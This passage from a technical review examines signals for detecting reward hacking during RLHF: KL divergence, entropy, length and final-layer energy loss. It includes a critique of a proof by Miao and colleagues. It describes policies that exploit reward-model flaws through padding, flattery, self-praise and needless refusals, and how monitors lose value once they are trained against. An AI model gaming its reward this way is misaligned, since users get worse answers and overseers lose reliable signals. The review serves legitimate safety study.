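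Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced exploits of roughly this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a judge model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, despite a KL penalty in the objective. Most of these exploits required no new ability. When asked, the original model used the chosen words in every trial and praised itself in 95% of them. Even so, after training on medical questions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

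Plotting the largest token-level log-ratios instead of the average would help expose the flattering word, whose log-ratio is about 4.6. But a policy that learns a required answer format also shifts a few tokens by a large amount, so someone would have to read the flagged tokens and decide which changes are harmful. Gao and colleagues likewise note that, in general, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and other changes can add a lot of KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

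### KL divergence and quality

KL rises during RL whether or not the answers improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty.

Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, but they varied the penalty in one set, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at a given KL was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy reward at that KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds generally, a low KL under a strong penalty is no more reassuring than the same KL early in an unpenalised run.

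Stopping early can still prevent a lot of harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Without regularisation, the policy ended with a median true reward of 9.16, compared with 16.37 for the SFT model. With the best KL penalty, it reached 16.81. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because they compared policies at equal KL, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared them at the end of training.

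Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the chi-squared divergence would be a better penalty. For RLHF, it is

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared gives a much heavier penalty to answers that the SFT model would almost never write. In the one-token example, KL is 4.5 and chi-squared is 97. If the word had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, KL would only double, to 9.1, but chi-squared would be about 9,800. In their RLHF experiment, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a difference too small to matter much. Chi-squared did give more consistent results, with a standard deviation over five random seeds of 0.07, compared with 0.27 for KL.

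They also prove a bound that could, in principle, confirm an improvement with no judge present during training. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ on the SFT model's answers, then, with both gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The bound is hard to use in practice. With $r$ at 0.8, even if a policy had changed nothing but the flattering word, the bound would guarantee real improvement only if the proxy gain exceeded 5.9 standard deviations. A full training run changes far more than one word. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, since a few rare answers with very large ratios can dominate the average.

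*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the proxy reward can rise without limit while KL stays close to zero if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that one in a million of the SFT model's answers receives a mistaken reward of 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward with a KL of about 0.08 nats. Its other answers are the same as before, so it is no more useful. A heavy tail always contains still higher rewards, which the policy can exploit even less often, with an even smaller KL. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

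Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have diverged from the original policy by about 13 nats and gained only about 0.02 points of average reward. This makes the heavy-tailed case unlikely for reward models like these, but a policy could still exploit the flattering word, which needs only a modest reward error. Their reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true of real errors.

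*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) tests simple statistics as detectors of reward hacking in image generation. The researchers optimised an image model against four reward models, and human experts judged that hacking of one of them began at step 200. The researchers compared 50 images, all for the same prompt, from each of several checkpoints. Neither the mean reward nor its standard deviation showed a clear anomaly at step 200. A KL divergence calculated for the hacked reward jumped from 9.2 to 20.0, but it jumped for the other three rewards too. The hacked reward's KL had fallen to 5.3 by step 300, although the hacking continued. These figures are only loose evidence about KL in RLHF, because each is specific to one reward model and does not measure the policy's overall distance from its starting point.

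### Entropy in successful runs

Falling entropy is a poor alarm by itself, because entropy also falls when training goes well. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this across a wide range of runs with no special measures to preserve entropy. They trained 11 models with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in validation performance. A simple formula connects performance $R$ with entropy $H$:

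$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve. Performance improves as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of $b-a$ at zero entropy. If entropy starts at 0.3 nats, for example, the formula predicts that a 73% fall brings 76% of the possible gain.

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that the policy already favours. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. This covariance stayed mostly positive throughout their training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes entropy rising when unlikely answers earn the reward. A rare exploit should therefore raise entropy slightly while it spreads and lower it once it dominates. A rare but correct solution would have the same effect, so the direction of the change cannot distinguish the two.

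The optimiser's settings also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) examines clipping in PPO-style updates under random rewards, which offer nothing useful to learn and no flaw to exploit. Even then, the limit on lowering a token's probability increases entropy, and the limit on raising it reduces entropy. A change in entropy after someone adjusts the clipping may therefore have nothing to do with the reward.

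*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a study of models trained with programmatic rewards, calls average entropy an "ambiguous diagnostic" of reasoning performance. One training method drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in the MATH500 test, about six points below the best method. A limit like Verma's would probably have stopped that run. Preserving entropy can evidently help, but it doesn't guarantee a healthy run. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, methods that preserve entropy beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. But when the 2026 study used Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed for the same purpose, accuracy in one run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses grew until they hit the token limit.

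Very low entropy may still be a reason to distrust a model's confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed further were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. All of this evidence comes from programmatic rewards, mostly in mathematics, but it is also relevant to energy loss, which Miao and colleagues link to entropy.

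### Response length

Length is the easiest of these signals to interpret, because it corresponds to a known flaw in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and co-authors found that reward was strongly correlated with length in reward models for long-form questions, technical questions and conversation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that under ordinary GRPO with a learned reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's average response on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales the reward to discourage needless length, the model's score on the same benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its responses averaged 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra length was evidently unnecessary. But ordinary GRPO also improved chat quality substantially, so growing length was a sign of padding in a run that was otherwise making progress.

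Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward. Verma traced one case to the way the training loss averaged over tokens, which favoured long correct answers over short ones, and fixed it by changing the averaging. Some hacks instead make responses shorter. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model was rewarded for labelling content correctly. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it gave little more than "True" or "False". A monitor should therefore look for large changes in length in either direction.

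Padding can distort the other two signals as well. A 300-token response with a KL of 20 nats averages 0.067 nats per token. If the policy adds 300 tokens of stock phrases at 0.01 nats each, the total rises to 23 nats but the average falls to 0.038. On a per-token plot, the policy would seem to be moving back towards the SFT model. Predictable padding also lowers the average entropy, so both averages need to be read alongside length.

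A steady length curve is weak evidence of a healthy run, particularly when the developer has penalised length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model by RLHF with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length curve would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their initial levels. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, using answers from the optimised policy.

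## Final-layer activations as a sign of reward hacking

KL divergence, entropy and length describe the policy's output. Miao and colleagues (ICML 2025) studied its internal activations and found that, during RLHF, the vectors leaving the final layer shrink relative to those entering it. The change is largest in answers that show signs of reward hacking. Their study provides most of the evidence for using final-layer activations to detect reward hacking.

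### How to calculate energy loss

Miao and colleagues measure the "energy" of a hidden state by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The term has nothing to do with electricity or computing cost. For one token, the energy loss of layer $\ell$ is the energy of the vector that enters the layer minus the energy of the vector that leaves it:

$$\Delta E_\ell = \lVert h_\ell^{\text{in}}\rVert_1 - \lVert h_\ell^{\text{out}}\rVert_1$$

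Suppose the final layer of a tiny model receives the vector (3, −2, 1) and returns (2, −1, 1). The energies are 6 and 4, so the energy loss is 2. If the layer had returned (4, −3, 1), with an energy of 8, the energy loss would have been −2. A rise in energy loss can therefore mean that the layer removes more energy than before or adds less.

An answer's energy loss is the average over its tokens, so a long answer doesn't get a higher value just for being long. But averaging can make a problem in one part of an answer harder to detect. If 300 ordinary tokens precede 100 tokens with twice the usual energy loss, the average rises by only 25%.

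Miao and colleagues claim that energy loss in the final layer rises gradually during RL, and that an excessive rise indicates reward hacking. Because some rise is ordinary, the usefulness of energy loss depends on telling when the rise is excessive.

### Models, data and labels

Miao and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each for both general dialogue and summarising Reddit posts: Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For dialogue, they fine-tuned the models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, then used Anthropic's public preference data to train the reward models and provide prompts for RL. For summaries, they used the Reddit TL;DR dataset for fine-tuning, reward modelling and RL. In the RL stage, they ran PPO for a single pass through the prompts and limited answers to 512 tokens.

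They tested the dialogue models on three sets of prompts. Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless come from the same source as the training prompts, whereas AlpacaFarm is a separate collection of instructions. For summarization, they used a test set from TL;DR.

Comparing hacked answers with normal ones required labels. GPT-4 labelled a dialogue answer as hacked if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating the same idea. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4 agreed with two human annotators 97.5% of the time. GPT-4 had trouble recognising hacked summaries, so the labels for these came from InfoRM, a method that looks for outliers among a reward model's activations. InfoRM agreed with the annotators on 95% of 200 cases.

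### Energy loss in hacked and normal answers

During ordinary PPO training, energy loss in the final layer rose gradually in all four models on both tasks. Miao and colleagues plotted histograms of energy loss for answers from the SFT model and for normal and hacked answers from the RL-trained policy. The RL-trained policy's answers generally had higher energy loss than the SFT model's, and its hacked answers had the highest. They report this pattern for every model on all four test sets.

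The comparison between the two groups of RL answers is the most informative part because both groups come from the same policy, so a difference in the amount of training cannot explain why one has higher energy loss. A curve that merely rises alongside hacking does not rule out that explanation. However, the groups differ in content, since GPT-4 selected the hacked answers for their padding, needless refusals and digressions. Energy loss might be high for any such text, whether or not a reward model encouraged it.

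The labelling makes it less likely that energy loss simply picks out refusals, because GPT-4 was instructed not to count a refusal as hacking if the request was truly unacceptable, such as one involving violence. The normal answers on Anthropic-Harmless therefore probably included many justified refusals. Miao and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing justified and needless refusals with similar wording.

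Miao and colleagues also measured energy loss in every layer before and after RLHF, for three of the models on the two Anthropic test sets. The final layer's energy loss rose in all six cases. Earlier layers sometimes behaved similarly, but the pattern varied across models and datasets. They suggest that the final layer is more reliable because it is closest to the output and captures richer information about meaning. They did not test this explanation, but the comparison supports their choice of layer.

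Most of the rise in energy loss comes from a drop in the energy of the vectors leaving the final layer. For example, if the average output energy falls from 48 to 47.2 during RL while the average input energy rises from 50 to 50.2, energy loss rises from 2 to 3, and the smaller output accounts for 0.8 of that increase. In this case, a developer could learn nearly as much by tracking output energy alone. Using the difference between input and output energy is still useful if some tokens have unusually large vectors both before and after the layer, because the subtraction cancels the shared excess.

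### Answers that drift away from the question

Miao and colleagues link energy loss to less relevant responses. In their examples, the policy often seems to fall back on stock material that the reward model scores highly. When a user asked what soil suits a cactus, the PPO-trained policy gave a reasonable answer but then added good wishes for the user's gardening and instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. When another user asked how serial killers in the 1970s and 1980s had escaped capture for so long, the policy refused to answer and recommended therapy and disconnecting from the internet. One hacked summary repeated the last few sentences of the original post almost word for word.

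To measure relevance, they used a score called contextual dependency strength, which compares how predictable an answer is with and without its prompt:

$$\text{dependency}(x,y)=\frac{\text{PPL}(y)-\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL stands for perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A lower perplexity means the text is easier for the model to predict. If the prompt makes an answer much more predictable, lowering its perplexity from 20 to 5, the score is 0.75. A stock refusal might have a perplexity of 4 without the prompt and 3.6 with it, which gives a score of only 0.1.

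Miao and colleagues found that, in the three models they tested, answers with excessively high energy loss tended to depend less on their prompts. They plot this relationship but give no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to compare with that of other signals. They also derive bounds that connect energy loss to output entropy and to the information an answer shares with its prompt.

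If energy loss rises mainly when answers become less relevant to their prompts, it may not rise when a policy learns to flatter, because flattery can depend heavily on the prompt. A chatbot that endorses a user's mistaken opinion, for example, has to use what the user wrote. GPT-4's labels could not have exposed this problem, because flattery was not among its criteria. The evidence from dialogue therefore covers padding, digressions and excessive caution, but not the flattery that OpenAI found in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

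### Training with a penalty on energy loss

Miao and colleagues also turned energy loss into a training method, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO). It subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score:

$$\hat r(y\mid x)=r(y\mid x)-\eta\,\left|\Delta E^{\text{SFT}}_{\text{final}}(x)-\Delta E^{\text{policy}}_{\text{final}}(x)\right|$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the SFT model has an energy loss of 2.0 on a prompt and the policy has 2.1, the policy loses 3.5 points of reward when $\eta$ is 35.

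The formula uses the absolute difference, so the policy would also lose 3.5 points if its energy loss fell to 1.9. Miao and colleagues describe EPPO as a penalty on increases, and they justify the absolute value by noting that energy loss consistently rose during RL in their experiments. The average did rise during ordinary PPO, but an individual answer could still have lower energy loss than the SFT model's, and EPPO would penalise it for that.

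The method takes little extra compute because a developer computes the SFT model's energy loss for each prompt once, before RL begins, and stores it. A KL penalty requires running the frozen SFT model on every new answer. But the policy's answers don't exist yet when the developer computes the stored values, so these must come from other text, presumably the SFT model's own answers. The energy-loss penalty then compares two models writing different answers, and part of the difference may reflect the wording instead of a change in how the policy processes text.

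Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of EPPO-trained policies with those of several alternatives, showing it each pair in both orders. The table gives EPPO's win, tie and loss percentages with Llama3-8B.

| EPPO's opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72 / 19 / 9 | 69 / 20 / 11 | 62 / 24 / 14 | 81 / 10 / 9 |
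| Plain PPO | 76 / 17 / 7 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 66 / 21 / 13 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69 / 22 / 9 | 52 / 30 / 18 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 46 / 32 / 22 |

EPPO's large margins over plain PPO partly reflect plain PPO's poor performance. On all three dialogue test sets, EPPO beat plain PPO more often than it beat the SFT model, which suggests that plain PPO left the model no better than it was before RL, and perhaps worse. This fits the win rates that Miao and colleagues tracked during training, which fell markedly for plain PPO in the later stages. The length penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it, partly because a short answer can still be an unnecessary refusal.

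PPO with a KL penalty is a stronger baseline because it stayed stable to the end. EPPO still won 51% of the comparisons with it on AlpacaFarm and lost 20%. Miao and colleagues tried five KL coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.5, and the table gives the AlpacaFarm result for the one that did best against EPPO. They also tried eight values of $\eta$ from 5 to 40. The best was 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries, and nearby values worked fairly well. So neither method had an obvious advantage in tuning, although the KL coefficients were widely spaced and a value between them might have done better.

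Other evaluators also preferred EPPO, so its advantage is unlikely to reflect only GPT-4's preferences. On AlpacaFarm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred EPPO in 50% of comparisons and PPO with a KL penalty in 23%. Two human annotators, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred them in 49% and 19%, respectively. For summaries, the annotators preferred EPPO in 51% of comparisons and the KL-penalised model in 20%.

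The improvement was less consistent in other models. With DeepSeek-7B, EPPO won 47% of comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm and lost 17%. With Mistral-7B on Anthropic-Harmless, it won 36% and lost 34%. EPPO beat the KL penalty with all four models on all four test sets, though sometimes only narrowly.

EPPO also compared well with methods that improve the reward model. Against InfoRM, the method used to label the summaries, it won 40% of comparisons on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 21%. Combining the two beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17%. This suggests that penalizing energy loss can prevent some problems that a better reward model does not.

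EPPO held down energy loss during training, and the hacked answers disappeared from its histograms. GPT-4 labelled the dialogue answers from their text, so those labels didn't rely on energy loss. The result is also stronger evidence than a correlation, because Miao and colleagues intervened on energy loss and the amount of hacking changed. But it doesn't prove that high energy loss causes hacking. A penalty on almost any quantity that changes during RL would restrain the policy to some extent, and a KL penalty also reduced hacking. Comparing EPPO with a penalty on an unrelated activation measure would show how much of the reduction depends on energy loss in particular.

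The penalty also makes energy loss less useful for monitoring, just as a length penalty makes the length curve less useful. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that this can happen with any diagnostic that becomes part of the training objective. A developer who uses EPPO would therefore need another signal to check for reward hacking.

### From a pattern to an alarm

Miao and colleagues do not specify how large a rise in energy loss counts as excessive. They also report no AUROC, recall or false-alarm rate, so their results don't show how well energy loss would work as a detector. Groups that look clearly different in a histogram can still overlap enough to cause many false alarms.

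If energy loss followed a bell curve with the same spread in normal and hacked answers, and the hacked average were two standard deviations higher, the AUROC would be about 0.92. But a threshold that caught 90% of hacked answers would also flag about 24% of normal ones. If 5% of all answers were hacked, only about one in six flagged answers would be hacked. The signal might still be useful for choosing which answers to read, but it would be a poor reason to reject an answer automatically.

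Averaging over many answers would make the signal less noisy and could help a developer decide when to stop a run. In the same example, if the hacked share grew from 5% to 25%, the average over all answers would rise by 0.4 standard deviations. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, that is far larger than the sampling error of about 0.03 standard deviations. But energy loss also rises among normal answers during RL, so the developer would need to know how much of an increase to expect without hacking, and Miao and colleagues don't provide that baseline.

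They don't report a lead time either. Their figures show both energy loss and GPT-4's win rates over training, so they could have chosen a threshold on some runs and tested on others whether energy loss crossed it before the win rate began to fall. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a developer could use energy loss to catch the decline early enough to save computing time, or only to confirm a decline already visible in the win rates.

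A useful threshold would probably have to be specific to each model, because hidden states differ in size between models and a vector with more entries tends to have a larger L1 norm. Expressing energy loss in standard deviations over a fixed set of SFT answers would help, as it does for reward scores. A developer would still need earlier runs with labelled answers to learn how many standard deviations are too many.

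### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of the energy-loss experiments as of December 2026. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call energy loss a "reliable, lightweight signal" that is "uniquely suited" to continuous monitoring, but they base this on the original study alone and add no experiments, so their endorsement is not additional evidence that the method works. They also write that the norm of the hidden states "drops precipitously" during hacking, whereas Miao and colleagues describe a gradual change over training.

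Some of the original researchers have since looked for hacking in the reward model's activations instead (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). Their main experiments compare a new penalty with KL but not with EPPO.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that the policy's final layer contains useful information. They took 100 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, they sorted a policy's answers by hand and kept eight hacked and eight normal ones, for a total of 1,600 answers. They ran each answer with its prompt through Llama3-8B-Instruct and averaged the final-layer hidden states over the tokens.

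Huang and colleagues compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.67 between two hacked answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between a hacked answer and a normal one. Hacked answers resembled one another much more than they resembled normal answers, even though each average included the prompt's tokens, which tend to make answers to the same prompt look more alike.

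These results do not replicate the finding about energy loss, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's size. The vectors (3, −2, 1) and (6, −4, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1, although their energies are 6 and 12. The vectors (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have the same energy but point in opposite directions. Hacked answers could therefore differ from normal ones in direction without differing in energy loss, or the reverse.

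A simpler explanation for the result is that the hidden states reflect the style of hacked answers, rather than a special internal state for hacking. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and training collapsed. Answers full of apologies would probably have similar hidden states because their wording is similar, and a program that counted apologies might separate them from normal answers just as well. To show that the hidden states carry information beyond style, researchers would need to compare hacked answers with normal ones written in a similar style.

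In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues ran the same answers through versions of the policy from training steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. The hidden states differed considerably between versions, so the policy itself had changed, not just the answers it wrote. But they did not compare these results with a run free of hacking, so the change may come from ordinary learning. A detector that relies on the direction of hidden states early in training may also become less accurate later, even on the same text.

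They also compared the hidden states of 100 answers that people preferred and 100 that people rejected. Two answers with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the difference grew steadily from layer 6 to layer 30 of the model's 32 layers. This agrees with Miao and colleagues' view that the late layers are a good place to look for reward hacking, although people can prefer a dishonest answer or reject one that isn't hacked.

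Huang and colleagues' training method, R2M, provides more practical evidence. It gives the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model as an extra input. They tested it with RLOO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. They measured the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage.

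| Training of Llama3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No RL | 22.9% |
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| RLOO, updating only the reward model's scoring layer | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| RLOO with R2M, but random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |

Regular updates to the reward model account for some of the improvement, since updating the scoring layer alone raised the win rate by 2.6 points. R2M added another 3.5 points. Its extra trainable parts cannot explain the gain by themselves, because the version with random noise had the same parts and did worse than ordinary RLOO. The hidden states evidently contained information that helped the reward model score answers.

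But R2M has to learn which features of the hidden states matter. When Huang and colleagues fed the hidden states to the reward model without this training, the win rate was only 24.4%, about the same as with noise. Energy loss needs no such training because a fixed formula reduces each hidden state to a single number. This makes energy loss much easier to monitor, but the formula discards the directional information that separated hacked from normal answers in the similarity study.

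## What final-layer energy loss measures

Miao and colleagues argue that as the final layer removes more energy, less information about the prompt reaches the answer, making the answer less relevant. They support this with measurements and a mathematical proof. A sound proof would give a reason to expect the same pattern in untested models, but this one has serious errors. Even the statement it tries to prove is about how much energy loss varies between answers, not how high it is.

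### The theorem and its threshold

The proof concerns mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures in nats how much knowing the prompt $X$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$. Suppose users send two prompts equally often. The mutual information is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, if the model gives each prompt its own fixed answer, and zero if it gives both the same stock refusal.

Theorem 3 of Miao and colleagues sets an upper bound on this quantity for any layer $\ell$:

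$$I(X;Y)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell+\alpha_\ell)^2\big]}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\log(2\pi\sigma^2)}{2}$$

Here $\Delta E_\ell$ is the energy loss, $\alpha_\ell$ is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy, and $\sigma$ is a positive constant. By Corollary 4, a rise in energy loss lowers the bound when energy loss is below $-\alpha_\ell$ and raises it when energy loss is above $-\alpha_\ell$. Miao and colleagues say that the effect of energy loss on relevance above $-\alpha_\ell$ "remains an open question".

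The bound becomes much simpler once one works out what $\alpha_\ell$ is. Energy loss is input energy minus output energy, so its average is the average input energy minus the average output energy, which is exactly $-\alpha_\ell$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta E_\ell+\alpha_\ell)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta E_\ell-\mathbb{E}[\Delta E_\ell])^2\right]=\text{Var}(\Delta E_\ell)$$

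The bound is therefore the variance of energy loss divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The average energy loss does not affect it. For example, three answers with energy losses of 10, 12 and 14 have the same variance, about 2.7, as three answers with losses of 15, 17 and 19, so the bound is the same for both groups. If energy loss rose by the same amount for every answer during RL, the theorem would imply nothing about relevance.

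The threshold in Corollary 4 is the mean energy loss. Unless all answers have the same energy loss, some must lie above the mean, presumably including hacked answers, which had the highest energy loss in the experiments. The corollary therefore does not settle the cases that matter most. If the energy loss of the third answer in the first group rose from 14 to 17, the variance would increase from 2.7 to 8.7, and the bound would allow the answers to carry more information about their prompts.

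Keeping $\alpha_\ell$ fixed at its value in the SFT model would not make the argument work. If the SFT model's mean energy loss were 12, losses of 15, 17 and 19 would have an average squared distance of 27.7 from that mean, compared with 2.7 for losses of 10, 12 and 14. The bound would rise as energy loss rose, but the explanation depends on the bound falling.

### Errors in the proof

The weaker statement about variance does not follow either. The proof begins with the mutual information between a layer's input and output vectors. A layer always gives the same output for the same input, so Miao and colleagues describe the output with a Dirac density, which is infinitely high at one point and zero everywhere else. They then drop this density from an integral as if it never exceeded 1, although it is infinite at its spike and even a value spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has a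 density of 10.

A small correction cannot fix this error. If the output vectors vary continuously, the mutual information between a deterministic layer's input and output is infinite, so no finite upper bound can be correct. Computers store hidden states with limited precision, which makes the information finite, but the proof would then need to use probabilities instead of densities.

The next problem is the proof's probability distribution over output vectors. Miao and colleagues use a one-dimensional Gaussian in the vector's energy, which integrates to 1 over energies but not over vectors, because many different vectors have the same energy. For vectors with two entries and an average energy of 10, the integral over vectors is about 40.

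Correcting this would add the logarithm of the total to the bound. The added term is only 3.7 nats in the two-entry example, but at least 6,900 nats for vectors with 4,096 entries whose average absolute value is 1. A single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 11.8 nats, so the corrected bound would be almost uninformative about relevance.

The third error is in the step from output energy to energy loss. Starting from the variance of the output energy, the proof uses Jensen's inequality to replace the average input energy with each answer's own input energy. This would be valid if input and output energies were independent, but a layer adds an update to its input, so a large input vector usually produces a large output vector. The step requires the variance of the output energy to be no greater than the variance of the energy loss. If the input energies are 40, 50 and 60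 and the output energies are 38, 48 and 58, the output energy has a variance of 66.7, but the energy loss is always 2 and has a variance of zero.

A small example shows that the theorem itself can fail. Suppose two equally common prompts lead to the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each vector produces a different answer, and both input vectors have an energy of 2. The mutual information is 0.69 nats. Energy loss is 1 in both cases, so its variance is zero and only the constant remains in the bound. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, the constant is −1.4 nats, which cannot be an upper bound because mutual information is never negative. A large enough $\sigma$ makes the bound true but uninformative. When $\sigma$ is about 51,000, the constant alone reaches 11.8 nats, the most that one token can carry, whatever the energy loss.

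### Output energy and entropy

Miao and colleagues also give a bound that depends only on output energy, which they call Theorem 6:

$$I(X;Y)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_\ell^{\text{out}}\rVert_1^2\big]}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\log(2\pi\sigma^2)}{2}$$

The January 2025 preprint by Miao and colleagues does not mention this theorem in its main text. The theorem seems to fit the experiments better than Theorem 3, because most of the rise in energy loss came from a drop in output energy, and this bound does fall when the output vectors shrink.

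The proof of Theorem 6 avoids the faulty use of Jensen's inequality but repeats the errors with the Dirac density and the Gaussian. It also derives a bound from the variance of output energy, then replaces the variance with the mean square, which is larger. Output energies of 48, 50 and 52 have a variance of 2.7 and a mean square of 2,503. If all three fell by 10, the mean square would drop to 1,603 while the variance stayed at 2.7. The bound therefore depends on the size of the vectors only because the last step loosens it.

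Vectors can shrink without losing information. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) shrank to (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), they would be as easy to tell apart as before. Yet with $\sigma$ at 0.01, the bound in Theorem 6 would be −3.2 nats.

Corollary 5 applies the bound from Theorem 3 to output entropy. Its proof assumes that the prompt completely determines the answer, which makes the entropy of the answers equal to the mutual information between prompt and answer. This would be true of a model that always picked the most likely token, but Miao and colleagues sampled answers during PPO at a temperature of 0.8. Suppose a model receives two equally common prompts and chooses with equal probability between two answers to each, and the two prompts share no answers. The entropy of the answers is 1.39 nats but the mutual information is only 0.69, so an upper bound on the mutual information does not limit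 the entropy.

The corollary also concerns a different entropy from the one developers monitor during RL, which is the model's uncertainty about its next token after reading the prompt. The proof assumes this uncertainty is zero. Miao and colleagues nonetheless use Corollary 5 to interpret EPPO, their training method that penalizes energy loss, as a form of RL that keeps entropy from dropping too far. The corollary cannot support this interpretation because it gives only an upper bound on entropy, and ruling out a large drop would require a lower bound. EPPO may preserve entropy in practice, but only measurements could establish that.

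### The measurements without the proof

The errors in the proof do not affect the experimental results, because Miao and colleagues observed those results directly in their models. They found, for example, that answers with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts.

The link between energy loss and prompt dependence is better understood as an empirical finding about the three models tested, and no theory guarantees that it will hold in others. The paper presents the link as a validation of its theory, but relevance fell where energy loss was excessive, and Corollary 4 makes no prediction there.

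Contextual dependency strength is a sensible measure of relevance because it estimates, for a single answer, much the same kind of information that Theorem 3 concerns. If the prompt makes each token of an answer more predictable by an average of $g$ nats, the score equals $1-e^{-g}$. The score of 0.75 in the earlier example corresponds to a gain of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats per token. One difference is that the score uses the answer's probability without any prompt, whereas mutual information uses its average probability over all prompts.

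No public reviews of the paper or replies from its authors that discuss the proof appear to be available as of December 2026.

### Before or after normalisation

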